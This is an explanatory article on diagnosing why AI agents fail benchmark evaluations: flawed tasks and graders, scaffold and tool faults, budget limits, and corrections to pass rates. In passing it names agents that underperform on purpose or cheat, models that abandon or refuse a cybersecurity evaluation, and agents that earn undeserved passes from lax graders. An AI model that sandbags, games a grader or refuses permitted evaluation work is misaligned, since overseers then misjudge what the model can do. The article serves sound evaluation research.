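# Why a capable AI agent can fail an evaluation, and how evaluators explain the failure

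## What a failed evaluation says about an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in repeated steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks and scoring the results, usually as pass or fail. An agent sometimes fails a task even though other evidence suggests it has the necessary skills. It may lack a skill after all, but a bug in the scoring script, a broken tool, too short a time limit or the model's refusal to do the work would produce the same score. People use these scores to decide which agents to sell, trust or restrict, so someone has to work out why the agent failed.

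### One task, from instruction to verdict

τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) from the company Sierra, tests how agents handle airline customers' requests, such as cancelling a reservation. The agent talks with a simulated customer, queries a database and must follow a written policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this benchmark as their worked example in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, and they divide an agent evaluation into parts roughly as follows.

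The model is the trained network, which only turns text into more text. The scaffold lets the model act. It consists of the prompts, the tools and the control loop that feeds each tool's result back to the model. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. The task supplies the instructions, the starting state of the environment (here a database that contains the customer's reservation) and a standard of success. The evaluation harness is the infrastructure that hosts the agent, records its steps and passes its work to the grader. The grader is the test, script, model or person that decides whether the agent passed. Some evaluators say "harness" when they mean the scaffold, so readers of published results have to check which meaning is intended.

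A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. It begins when the agent receives its inputs, such as the airline's policy, the list of tools and perhaps a system prompt that the model's provider adds. The benchmark, the scaffold and the provider each supply some of these, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly which inputs the agent received. The model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, for example to look up the reservation. The scaffold executes the call and returns the result or an error message, and the model takes its next step, which may be to ask the customer a question (a second language model plays the customer) or to cancel the reservation. This loop continues until the agent judges that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The grader then compares the result with an answer key.

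The transcript records the run's instructions, model output, tool calls and tool results, but it does not by itself settle whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates the transcript from the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent might finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the database holds a reservation. A run can also be graded as a failure although the agent did what the task asked, which evaluators can call a false fail. In one τ-Bench Airline task, the agents cancelled correctly but failed because of a type error in the grading (a mismatch between kinds of data). Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks.

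Even a correct failing score gives evaluators little information about an agent. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same score as one that deletes a branch of a code repository.

### Capability and performance

Researchers studying the human mind faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers comparing machines with people had neglected this distinction, and used studies of infants to show why it is useful. Infants drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed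 infants a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They seem to know that things fall, and poor motor control is the more likely reason they drop toys.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. AI evaluators mostly call competence "capability". Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily doubt that a language model's successes show competence, but seldom doubt that its failures show a lack of it. They call the assumption that a failed test always means a missing capacity "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which lower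 the score but are not part of the capacity being tested.

Extra demands in the task are the most familiar of these. In a 2024 experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Hu and Frank tested whether models track subject-verb agreement. They asked models which of two sentences was better English, and also compared the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gave better results, since judging grammar is a different skill from following it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar case from false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A base model, which has had no training in following instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format but still show that understanding in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

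Limits on computation can also hide a capability. One experimental model refines its internal state over repeated passes before it answers. On one sentence-completion problem, it favoured the wrong word after a few passes and the right one after more. Interference inside the network can hide a capability as well. A model that has learned a general method for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) can still fail at new sums because answers it memorised earlier disrupt that method.

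Agent evaluations impose many extra demands and tight limits. An agent that can apply an airline's rules may fail because it writes a date in a format that the booking tool rejects, or because it reaches the step limit one call before making the cancellation. Interference is harder to catch because it is rarely visible in a transcript.

A definition of capability has to allow for all this without making every model capable of everything. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defines a model as capable of X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. The full version requires some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling settings, scaffold) in which the following conditional holds reliably across many instances of X: if aiming at X best explains the model's output, then the model succeeds at X.

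The authors use a behavioural test for "trying", a word that here implies no will or intention. A model that is trying to add should change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the wording does. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the user asks gets 23 + 34 right, but it would presumably answer 57 to 24 + 34 as well, so it was not adding. The same test applies to the airline task, where the tool call should change with the reservation number but not with the customer's politeness.

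On this account, evaluators can learn little about the model from many failures. The word "reliably" allows for occasional failure, so an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs needs no special explanation for the one in five it fails. A refusal is not an attempt, so it does not count as a failed one. Harding and Sharadin would have evaluators discard the outputs that were not attempts and measure success on the rest, but they warn that the evidence gets weaker as fewer attempts remain. They also admit that behaviour alone will not always show what a model was trying to do.

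### "It could have done it"

One objection to this definition is that it lets an agent's defender explain away any failure. It requires only that *some* set of conditions would bring success, and nobody can try them all. The defender can always say that the agent would have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more time. No test could disprove a claim that general, so it deserves no weight. The defender has to name a specific change that would produce success, so that somebody can make the change and see whether the agent succeeds.

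Firestone describes a failure that persisted after researchers removed a possible excuse for it. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts could be to blame. So researchers placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with comparable experience, and he never acquired the syntax. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, Nim's failure is much better evidence of a missing capacity than chimpanzees' failure to speak.

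A change that makes the agent succeed doesn't always show that it has the capacity being tested. Harding and Sharadin exclude "gerrymandered" conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer, because the model is then repeating what the user wrote instead of attempting the task. In the grammar case, Millière and Rathkopf similarly require that the demand the tester removes be conceptually independent of the capacity in question. A tester can fairly tell the airline agent which date format the tool accepts, but not which clause of the policy applies if applying the policy is the skill under test.

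It can be hard to tell whether an agent failed because it lacks the ability being tested or because something else got in the way. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average people at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they lacked a general competence in analogical reasoning. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. People can still disagree about whether counting is part of the analogy or a separate obstacle, but anyone can test the group's explanation by giving a model an interpreter and checking whether it does better.

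A failure is some evidence that an agent lacks a capability, even before anyone has tested another explanation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, says that the inference from failure to a missing capacity holds only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having that capacity. That seems right, but it also means that anyone defending the agent has to offer an explanation that is equally good. An untested hunch about the prompt hardly qualifies when the agent has failed the same task forty times.

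### Grounds for thinking an agent capable

An agent's failure is puzzling only if there is some evidence that the agent is capable. That evidence may be success on component skills, on similar tasks, or on the same task in a different setup, and its strength varies widely.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), has an exact way to measure a component. For a step X that depends on earlier steps, its prerequisites, the paper defines

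Cap(X; a) = P(X succeeds | do(prerequisites = a)),

where "do" means that the experimenter puts the prerequisites into state a instead of waiting to see what the model produces. When the experimenter supplies nothing, the result is the model's natural capability. Supplying correct prerequisites gives its intrinsic capability, and supplying corrupted ones gives its resilience capability. In the airline task, the decision to cancel depends on an earlier judgement about whether the policy allows it. Suppose the agent acts correctly in 50% of runs when left alone and in 95% when the tester supplies the right judgement. The cancelling is then sound and the trouble lies in the judgement. Resilience matters especially for agents, because an agent's early mistake stays in its context and every later step has to build on it.

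An agent can be good at every step of a long task and still usually fail the task. If it gets each step of a twenty-step task right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it cannot recover from any of them, it will finish correctly in only about 36% of runs. Failure at a long task is therefore less surprising than a list of the agent's skills would suggest.

Success on similar tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tester judges what counts as similar, and a change that looks small, such as shuffling an alphabet, may make a task much harder. Comparing agents can help identify the cause of a failure. Kirgis and colleagues began their search for flawed tasks by looking for very low success across all agents and for relatively more failures among the more capable ones, a pattern that suggests the task is at fault.

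The strongest evidence that an agent can do a task it failed is success at the same task in another set-up, because then someone has already found a change that works. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people outperformed language models on subject-verb agreement across nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

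### What a wrong fail costs

El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that organisations use evaluation results to approve a deployment, widen its scope, roll it back or grant an agent more autonomy. They add that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness. If a company blames the agent for such a failure in a product test, it goes without an agent that could have done the work, or spends time repairing a part that wasn't at fault.

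In a test for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, a wrong fail makes a dangerous model look safe. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute who found that they had been underestimating models in a cybersecurity evaluation. Some models had ended the task abruptly or stopped engaging with it, and the scoring counted both as failures. The researchers might have concluded from the scores alone that the models were technically incapable of cyberattacks. Anyone who later found a way round the refusals would have had the capability that the test had apparently ruled out.

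The purpose of the test also affects what a failure shows. A buyer gets the whole agent, so a fault in the scaffold is a fault in the product, however good the model is. An attacker can replace the scaffold, so a safety tester needs to know what the model can do under the best conditions an attacker could arrange. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about token budgets, which cap how much text a model may process. A tight budget makes a benchmark score misleading if the score is presented as a measure of a general capacity for cyberattacks. The score is accurate if it is presented as a measure of one model with one scaffold and one budget, but it is then a mistake to generalise from it.

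Excusing a genuine failure also does harm. A company may deploy an agent that cannot do the job, or a developer may restrict a harmless model. An evaluator who wants to explain the failure away is no more useful than one who never questions it.

### The order of diagnosis

A failed run is evidence about what a model can do only if the verdict is correct, the set-up gave the model a fair chance and the model was trying. Evaluators should check these conditions before looking for a mistake in the agent's reasoning, because the agent may not have made one.

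1. Check the verdict. Did the agent in fact do what the task asked, and could any agent have done it?
2. Check the set-up: the scaffold, the tools, and the limits on steps, time and tokens.
3. Check whether the agent was trying, or whether it refused, gave up, cheated or underperformed on purpose.
4. Find the step where the run went wrong.
5. Test the explanation by changing the suspected cause and running the agent again.
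6. Record what stays unexplained, and do not file it under inability by default.
7. Explain the result to the agent, if it is going to try again, and to its overseers: the developer's management, outside evaluator, regulator or deployer who must act on it.

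## Checking the task and the grader

A wrong fail is either a false fail or a run at a broken task, which no agent could have passed. A task may be broken because its answer key contradicts the instructions or because a website it relies on has disappeared. Evaluators have to tell the two kinds of wrong fail apart because they correct for them differently. They change a false fail to a pass, but they leave a run at a broken task out of the count because it gives no information about the agent's ability.

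### How to check a verdict

Transcripts are long, so it makes sense to start with the tasks whose results look odd. Kirgis and colleagues used two warning signs on τ-Bench Airline. One was low success across all agents (below 5%), and the other was better agents doing worse. The first is the weaker sign, because a sound task can simply be hard. The second is harder to explain if the task is sound. One possible reason for it is an answer key that expects the agent to break a rule, so that a careful agent fails by obeying the rule while a careless one sometimes gives the expected answer by accident.

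In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend doing the same kind of inspection in pilot runs before publishing a benchmark. They add in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist that if agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and that if agents succeed only at difficult ones, they may have found a shortcut.

An evaluator with results from a single agent can't see these patterns and has to examine the parts of the task directly: the instruction, the reference solution (the worked answer that the benchmark's author supplies), the grader and the environment. Each can look fine on its own but contradict another. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. One instruction tells the agent to use a file called ecg_1000hz.csv,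 but the reference solution reads a different file. Another asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as text. The grader searches that list for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will fail.

Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review. Tu and colleagues think benchmark authors overlook such faults because they know their own solution too well and assume the choices they made are obvious to everyone.

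Running the reference solution through the grader takes little effort. If the grader rejects it, the task or the grader is faulty. A pass shows that at least one solution can succeed, but the grader may still reject other valid ones.

The evaluator then judges the agent's submission against the instructions, ideally without knowing the score. Someone who knows that the grader rejected the work may look for reasons to agree with the grader, or to disagree if they are defending the agent. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt, transcript, submission and answer key for runs of τ-Bench Airline, and asked whether the grader should have accepted the work. They write that they withheld the grader's result, but the first step in their published rubric is to check that the run failed, so the models may not have been entirely blind to the result.

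The order of the remaining questions in that rubric is worth copying because it stops an evaluator from excusing a real mistake just because the task was also ambiguous. The judge first asks whether the agent clearly broke the written policy, then whether it ignored what the customer asked for. If either answer is yes, the judge stops there and the failure counts against the agent. The judge looks for a fault in the benchmark only if both answers are no. There are three possible faults: an answer key that conflicts with the policy, one that conflicts with what the tools returned, or a request that has several reasonable readings when the key accepts only one.

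Finally, a person should confirm the finding. Kirgis and colleagues found the 25 flawed tasks by checking all 50 by hand. Their check confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 had flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flagged. The models missed only one or two flawed tasks each but raised many false alarms. An evaluator who accepted GPT-5's list without checking it would have thrown out 12 sound tasks.

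People don't always agree on which tasks are flawed either. A team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark separately and flagged 24 tasks as flawed. The two teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks.

### τ-Bench Airline after the check

In nine of the flawed tasks, the answer key conflicts with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight have ambiguous instructions, including one that mentions a "wasted" certificate without defining it. Eight contain database or grading errors. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changes the price but not the cabin.

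Kirgis and colleagues then recalculated the scores of 13 models without these tasks. They used pass^5, the probability that an agent passes a task in all five runs. The average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, and they describe the increase as capability that the flawed tasks had hidden.

It helps to work out what the models scored on the tasks that were removed. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed, so the original average is the midpoint between the score on the sound tasks and the score x on the flawed ones:

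20.8 = (40.0 + x) / 2, which gives x = 1.6.

The models scored about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so the average doubled almost entirely from removing tasks that models almost never passed in all five runs, and no model's performance improved. Removing any 25 tasks with scores near zero would also have doubled the average, even if those tasks had been sound but difficult. The size of the increase is therefore no evidence for the 40.0% figure, which is supported only by the manual check of each task.

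Agents with a low pass^5 may still have passed some runs. An agent that guesses the intended reading of an ambiguous instruction half the time will pass all five runs only about 3% of the time. The average single-run pass rate may have changed much less than the average pass^5.

### How often a fail is wrong

τ-Bench Airline may be an unusually bad case. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked at five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. In July 2026 they took 150 published runs, all of which the benchmarks had scored as failures, and labelled them in two stages. The first stage sorts each run into genuine failure, false fail, broken task or unclear. Only the genuine failures go on to the second stage, which asks where the agent went wrong (a later section takes up those results). The order keeps the benchmark's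 faults from counting as the agent's.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed at either stage, plus 30 sampled from the runs on which they had agreed. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues used the label both models had given.

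They found that 15.3% of the fails were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). False fails made up 10.7% of the runs and broken tasks 4.7%. Another 3.3% remained unclear.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
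| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The differences seem to follow from how each benchmark grades. WebArena's false fails came from matching the agent's answer against a fixed text. In one run, the agent correctly listed which five of the ten most popular posts on a books forum recommended a single book, but the grader still failed it. WorkArena looks up particular records and fields in business software, so a correct answer is less likely to fail because of its wording, and the audit found no false fails among its 24 runs.

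In one broken task from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, agents had to report the computer's battery percentage, but the folder where the operating system would keep it was empty. In AssistantBench, agents work on the live web, where they ran into search engines that didn't work and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

The ranking is uncertain because each benchmark has so few runs. The method Dong and colleagues used for their overall interval gives a range of 0% to about 14% for WorkArena and about 10% to 42% for WebArena. They say the figures for single benchmarks show that errors happen at a material rate but shouldn't be used as precise estimates.

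The overall interval also has a weakness, because it accounts for which runs they happened to sample but not for disagreement about the labels. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one model judged 7.7% of the fail verdicts wrong, the other model and one group of people each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other group judged 20.2% wrong. These were mostly the difficult cases, so the disagreement overall is probably smaller, but the estimated share of wrong verdicts still depends a good deal on who reviews the runs.

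How many false fails the models detect also depends on whether they have screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 runs and Claude on 13. The number of false fails detected fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. An evaluator who has only a text log of a computer-use agent should expect to miss around 40% of the false fails that these models could find with screenshots.

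### Coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software and tests check the repaired code. Human reviewers created it by removing unreliable tasks from an earlier version. In February 2026, OpenAI published another audit, this time of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026) and The Decoder's report on the audit.

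The 59.4% rate does not apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems with many failures. The flawed problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the full set of 500. But if an agent fails one of the problems that other models often fail, the tests are more likely than not to be flawed. The evaluator still has to check whether the flaw caused the failure, because an agent can write bad code for a problem with bad tests.

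A fault in shared scoring code can distort many results even when no individual task is defective. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, found such a fault in HCAST, its collection of software tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that the bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance look 16% lower than it was. Evaluators are unlikely to find this kind of error by reading instructions and answer keys. They have to trace a submission through the scoring code and check the resulting score.

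### Automated audits

Checking tasks by hand takes expertise and time, so several groups have tried to automate it. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings and asks it to find contradictions. The model works out what the task requires, then checks the solution, grader, instruction and environment in turn, and merges findings that a single repair would fix. Evaluators can also include an agent's program and its grading log, which helps when a fault only shows up on a solution the benchmark's author didn't think of.

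Tu and colleagues measured the audit's accuracy on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had independently reviewed. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks to fix 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of these issues exactly, but the best single model found only 13. The audit cost less than $15, but people then had to sort through its 383 findings. Many were duplicates or matters of taste, though some were real faults that the experts had missed. All five models noticed that the reference solution for one task silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned.

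*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor is itself an AI agent that can open files and run commands. It follows a rubric that classifies faults by where they occur (instruction, environment or evaluation) and by severity. An agent with enough expertise could work around a minor fault, while a major one makes the task unsolvable. The auditor reported major faults in 25.7% of tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where grading often depends on a language model's judgement.

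Some of these findings by the auditor are mistaken. Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major findings by hand and judged 73% correct by a strict standard and 91% at least partly correct. They also compared the auditor's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed without seeing the auditor's results. Of the 21 issues those repairs addressed, the auditor had found 14 exactly (66.7%), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches.

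The auditor did better when it could read transcripts of actual runs as well as the task's files. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of the major findings it made this way on SWE-bench Verified, and 23 held up by the strict standard. Across several benchmarks, when the auditor had read only the task files, it had reported as major only about half of the major issues it found with transcripts. Anyone investigating a failed run already has the transcript, so there is little reason to leave it out of the audit.

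Neither of these audits has a category for a tool that misreports its own effects. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, test for this by turning a tool's description into an executable contract, a set of conditions that a program can check. The program records the state of the environment before and after calling the tool, then compares the change with the description. They confirmed seven defects across 34 tools in four benchmarks, most of which they first found by reading the code.

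One of the defective tools edits scheduled payments in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against attacks on their tools. When an agent uses it to stop a payment from recurring, the tool ignores that change but returns a message that the payment has been updated. If the agent then fails the task because the payment still recurs, the tool caused the failure, even though the update looks successful in the transcript.

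Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the contract checker by planting defects in the tools. All 25 flags it raised on these tools were correct, but it missed most of the defects, usually because none of its trial calls triggered them. It also wrongly flagged two of five control cases. A flag is therefore a good reason to inspect a tool, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the tool works correctly.

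A confirmed defect may be unrelated to the failure under investigation. Bellibatlu and colleagues found two defects in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-Bench, and replayed ten of the benchmark's reference solutions to see whether the defects changed the verdicts. None triggered either defect. Before attributing a failure to a faulty tool, an evaluator needs to find the call in the transcript that triggered the defect.

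### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an agent passes 40% of its runs on a computer-use benchmark, and nobody has audited that benchmark. The rates that Dong and colleagues measured allow a rough correction. Out of 100 runs, 60 failed. If 10.7% of those were false fails, 6.4 runs should have passed. If 4.7% were attempts at broken tasks, 2.8 runs should not count at all. The corrected pass rate is

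(40 + 6.4) / (100 − 2.8) = 46.4 / 97.2 ≈ 48%.

In general, for a pass rate p, a false-fail rate f among the failures and a broken-task rate b among the failures, the corrected rate is

(p + f(1 − p)) / (1 − b(1 − p)).

The corrected figure is about 45% using the low ends of the audit's intervals for both rates, and about 53% using the high ends. The uncertainty is as large as the correction, so a careful report would give the range.

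The calculation also assumes that this agent's failures resemble the ones in the audit, which may well be untrue. A weak agent fails many runs through its own mistakes, so false fails should make up a smaller share of its failures. For an agent that passes 10% of its runs, the same rates would double the score to about 20%, which is hard to believe. A very strong agent makes few mistakes, so the benchmark could be responsible for most of its remaining failures, and the audit's rates would then correct the score too little. Auditing a sample of the agent's own failures is much safer than using a rate from another agent's failures.

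With an average rate of 15.3%, a failed run on these benchmarks is probably a genuine failure, but evaluators can't tell from the average which runs are the exceptions.

### Undeserved passes

A serious objection is that an audit of failures alone can only raise a score, because it never finds a pass that the agent didn't earn. Dong and colleagues sampled no passes and acknowledge that their audit doesn't estimate how many were wrong. A developer who corrects undeserved failures but not unearned passes will end up with a flattering score, even if every correction is right.

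Undeserved passes are common enough to matter. Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found seven in which the grader's verdict did not reliably indicate success. In 38% of the tasks in τ-Bench Airline, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the database as it was. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the tasks, and it outscored an agent based on GPT-4o. Because it does the same thing every time, its pass^5 is also 38%, well above the original 20.8% average of the 13 models that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

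This casts some doubt on the corrected 40.0% as well. In 13 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. An agent may be able to pass some of these by doing nothing, and the average doesn't show how many passes came from agents that understood the rules.

Other benchmarks pass incorrect work for different reasons. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test data but never the data's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues calculate that it overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, credited agents with one type of database attack if the command SLEEP appeared anywhere in a log, even if the database hadn't run it. This raised scores by 32.5 points. Dong and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the audited fails on WebArena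 were wrong, but WebArena also gave undeserved passes, and Zhu and colleagues put the overstatement at 1.4 to 5.2 points.

A single fault in a tool can produce an undeserved pass and a false fail on the same task. One of the τ²-bench defects lets an agent add data to a suspended phone line, which the tool's description forbids. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 test runs that did this, and the grader passed all of them. After they repaired the tool so that it refused, the grader failed all of them. They designed these runs to expose the defect, so the results don't measure how often real agents benefit from it.

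The errors can't be assumed to cancel out, because they vary too much between benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues also found large errors that lower scores. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. For the agent with a 40% pass rate, about 19% of its passes would have to be undeserved to cancel the correction to 48%, and that is quite possible on some of these benchmarks.

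The objection matters if the evaluator wants to publish a corrected score. The evaluator then has to sample passes as well as failures, apply the same rubric to both and correct the errors in both. The objection doesn't matter for explaining one failed run, because the evaluator only needs to establish whether that verdict was right, and other agents' lucky passes don't affect that.

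## Checking the scaffold, the tools and the budget

A run can be correctly marked as a failure even if the set-up didn't give the model a fair chance. A model can't finish a task if its browser keeps crashing or the scaffold has cut off half the instructions.

Agents often run into barriers in the scaffold or the environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a code library that they can't import. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, then used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had met at least one such barrier.

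A barrier that an agent runs into doesn't always cause it to fail. On two of the three benchmarks, almost every run, successful or not, contained at least one failed tool call. An error message is a good place to start reading, but the evaluator then has to check whether the agent recovered and, if it didn't, whether another approach available to it would have worked.

### Signs in the transcript

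A faulty tool usually returns the same error even when the agent varies its request sensibly. If the error disappears once the agent supplies the right arguments, the tool works and the agent was misusing it. The evaluator should also check that the prompt describes the tool's syntax correctly, because an agent that follows a wrong description looks much like one that can't follow instructions. When a tool is missing, the agent may call a tool that doesn't exist or improvise a poor substitute, so it helps to compare its calls with the list of tools it received.

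Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail without producing an error message, so a run that ends after a step or two with an empty reply is suspect. Scaffolds can also break when a provider changes its interface. Several stopped working when OpenAI removed the "stop" parameter for its o3 and o4-mini models.

Conflicting instructions are harder to spot because the agent's behaviour looks reasonable. AssistantBench, the benchmark of tasks on the live web, requires a blank answer when the agent can't find the information. The scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used required an answer in every case, plus a separate marker set to "false". Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. An evaluator can find such conflicts by comparing the scaffold's prompt with the task's instructions.

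An agent that has lost part of its context repeats work it has already done or contradicts something it established earlier. The stored transcript can be misleading because it may contain the whole history even when the scaffold sent the model only the latest part. The evaluator needs the actual requests sent to the model.

A run that hits a time or token limit often stops in the middle of an action. Sometimes the agent notices that its budget is running out and submits whatever it has. To check for both problems, METR plots an agent's score against the number of tokens used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. A curve that is still rising at the limit suggests that the budget was too small, and a sudden jump just before the limit suggests that the agent rushed to submit. A larger budget doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings for models,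 and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

An agent can also run out of time while waiting. If many runs share one model, an agent may start an interactive session that expires while the agent is queued for its next turn. Long gaps between timestamps suggest that this happened.

When a website blocks an agent, the agent gets a CAPTCHA, an access-denied error or a blank page. The task is broken if the site blocks every agent, but if it blocks only one browsing tool or only the evaluator's servers, the problem is in the set-up and another evaluator may get a different result.

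When a machine runs out of memory, the operating system may kill a program, often leaving just the word "Killed" in the output. The agent can easily misread this as a bug in its own code and spend the rest of the run trying to fix it. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Snorkel AI's page on the revised command-line benchmark, eight tasks had allowed too little processing power, memory or time for even the reference solutions to finish consistently. Running a reference solution once might miss the problem, so it's worth running it several times on the same machine settings as the agent.

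An agent may fail because the provider is serving a different version of the model than the evaluators expect, and a transcript won't reveal this. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name, without notice. Services that resell access to models may also supply a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. An unexplained drop in scores between two dates may be the only sign.

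A set-up can also help an agent unfairly. One scaffold in τ-Bench's official repository included real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this by analysing the transcripts after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results.

### METR's three kinds of failure

After finding a fault, evaluators still have to decide what to do about the score. METR proposed a procedure in its 2024 guidelines for testing models for dangerous capabilities. METR wanted the score to reflect what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra training or with better tools, since someone who stole or misused the model might supply both. The guidelines therefore sort failures by how easily someone could fix them.

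A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. All bugs count as spurious, including a scaffold that cuts off the instructions, and so do some model behaviors, such as refusing on ethical grounds. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR calls the remaining cases tradeoffs, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks.

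Evaluators first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure turns up in the test, they may fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures uncorrected. For tradeoffs, they can either correct the failures as they would spurious ones or do their best on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain in the test.

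Counting the run as a success seems too generous when explaining a particular failure. An agent that never saw the second half of its instructions might also have failed with the full text. Rerunning it with the full text would provide evidence either way.

The boundaries between the classes can be surprising. If a browsing tool doesn't display part of one website, METR treats the problem as a tradeoff rather than a bug, because code written for that site won't help with others. METR also distinguishes consistent errors from scattered ones. If a model always assumes its tasks will be easy, a little training or a line in the prompt might correct the habit. But METR classes the failure as real when a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take, because this shows poor judgement.

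Some warning signs appear in the scores. Low success rates on easy tasks suggest a poor set-up, as do very uneven results on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. METR adds that the total score should not fall when evaluators exclude or repeat runs. If it does, somebody may be trying to make the model look weaker than it is.

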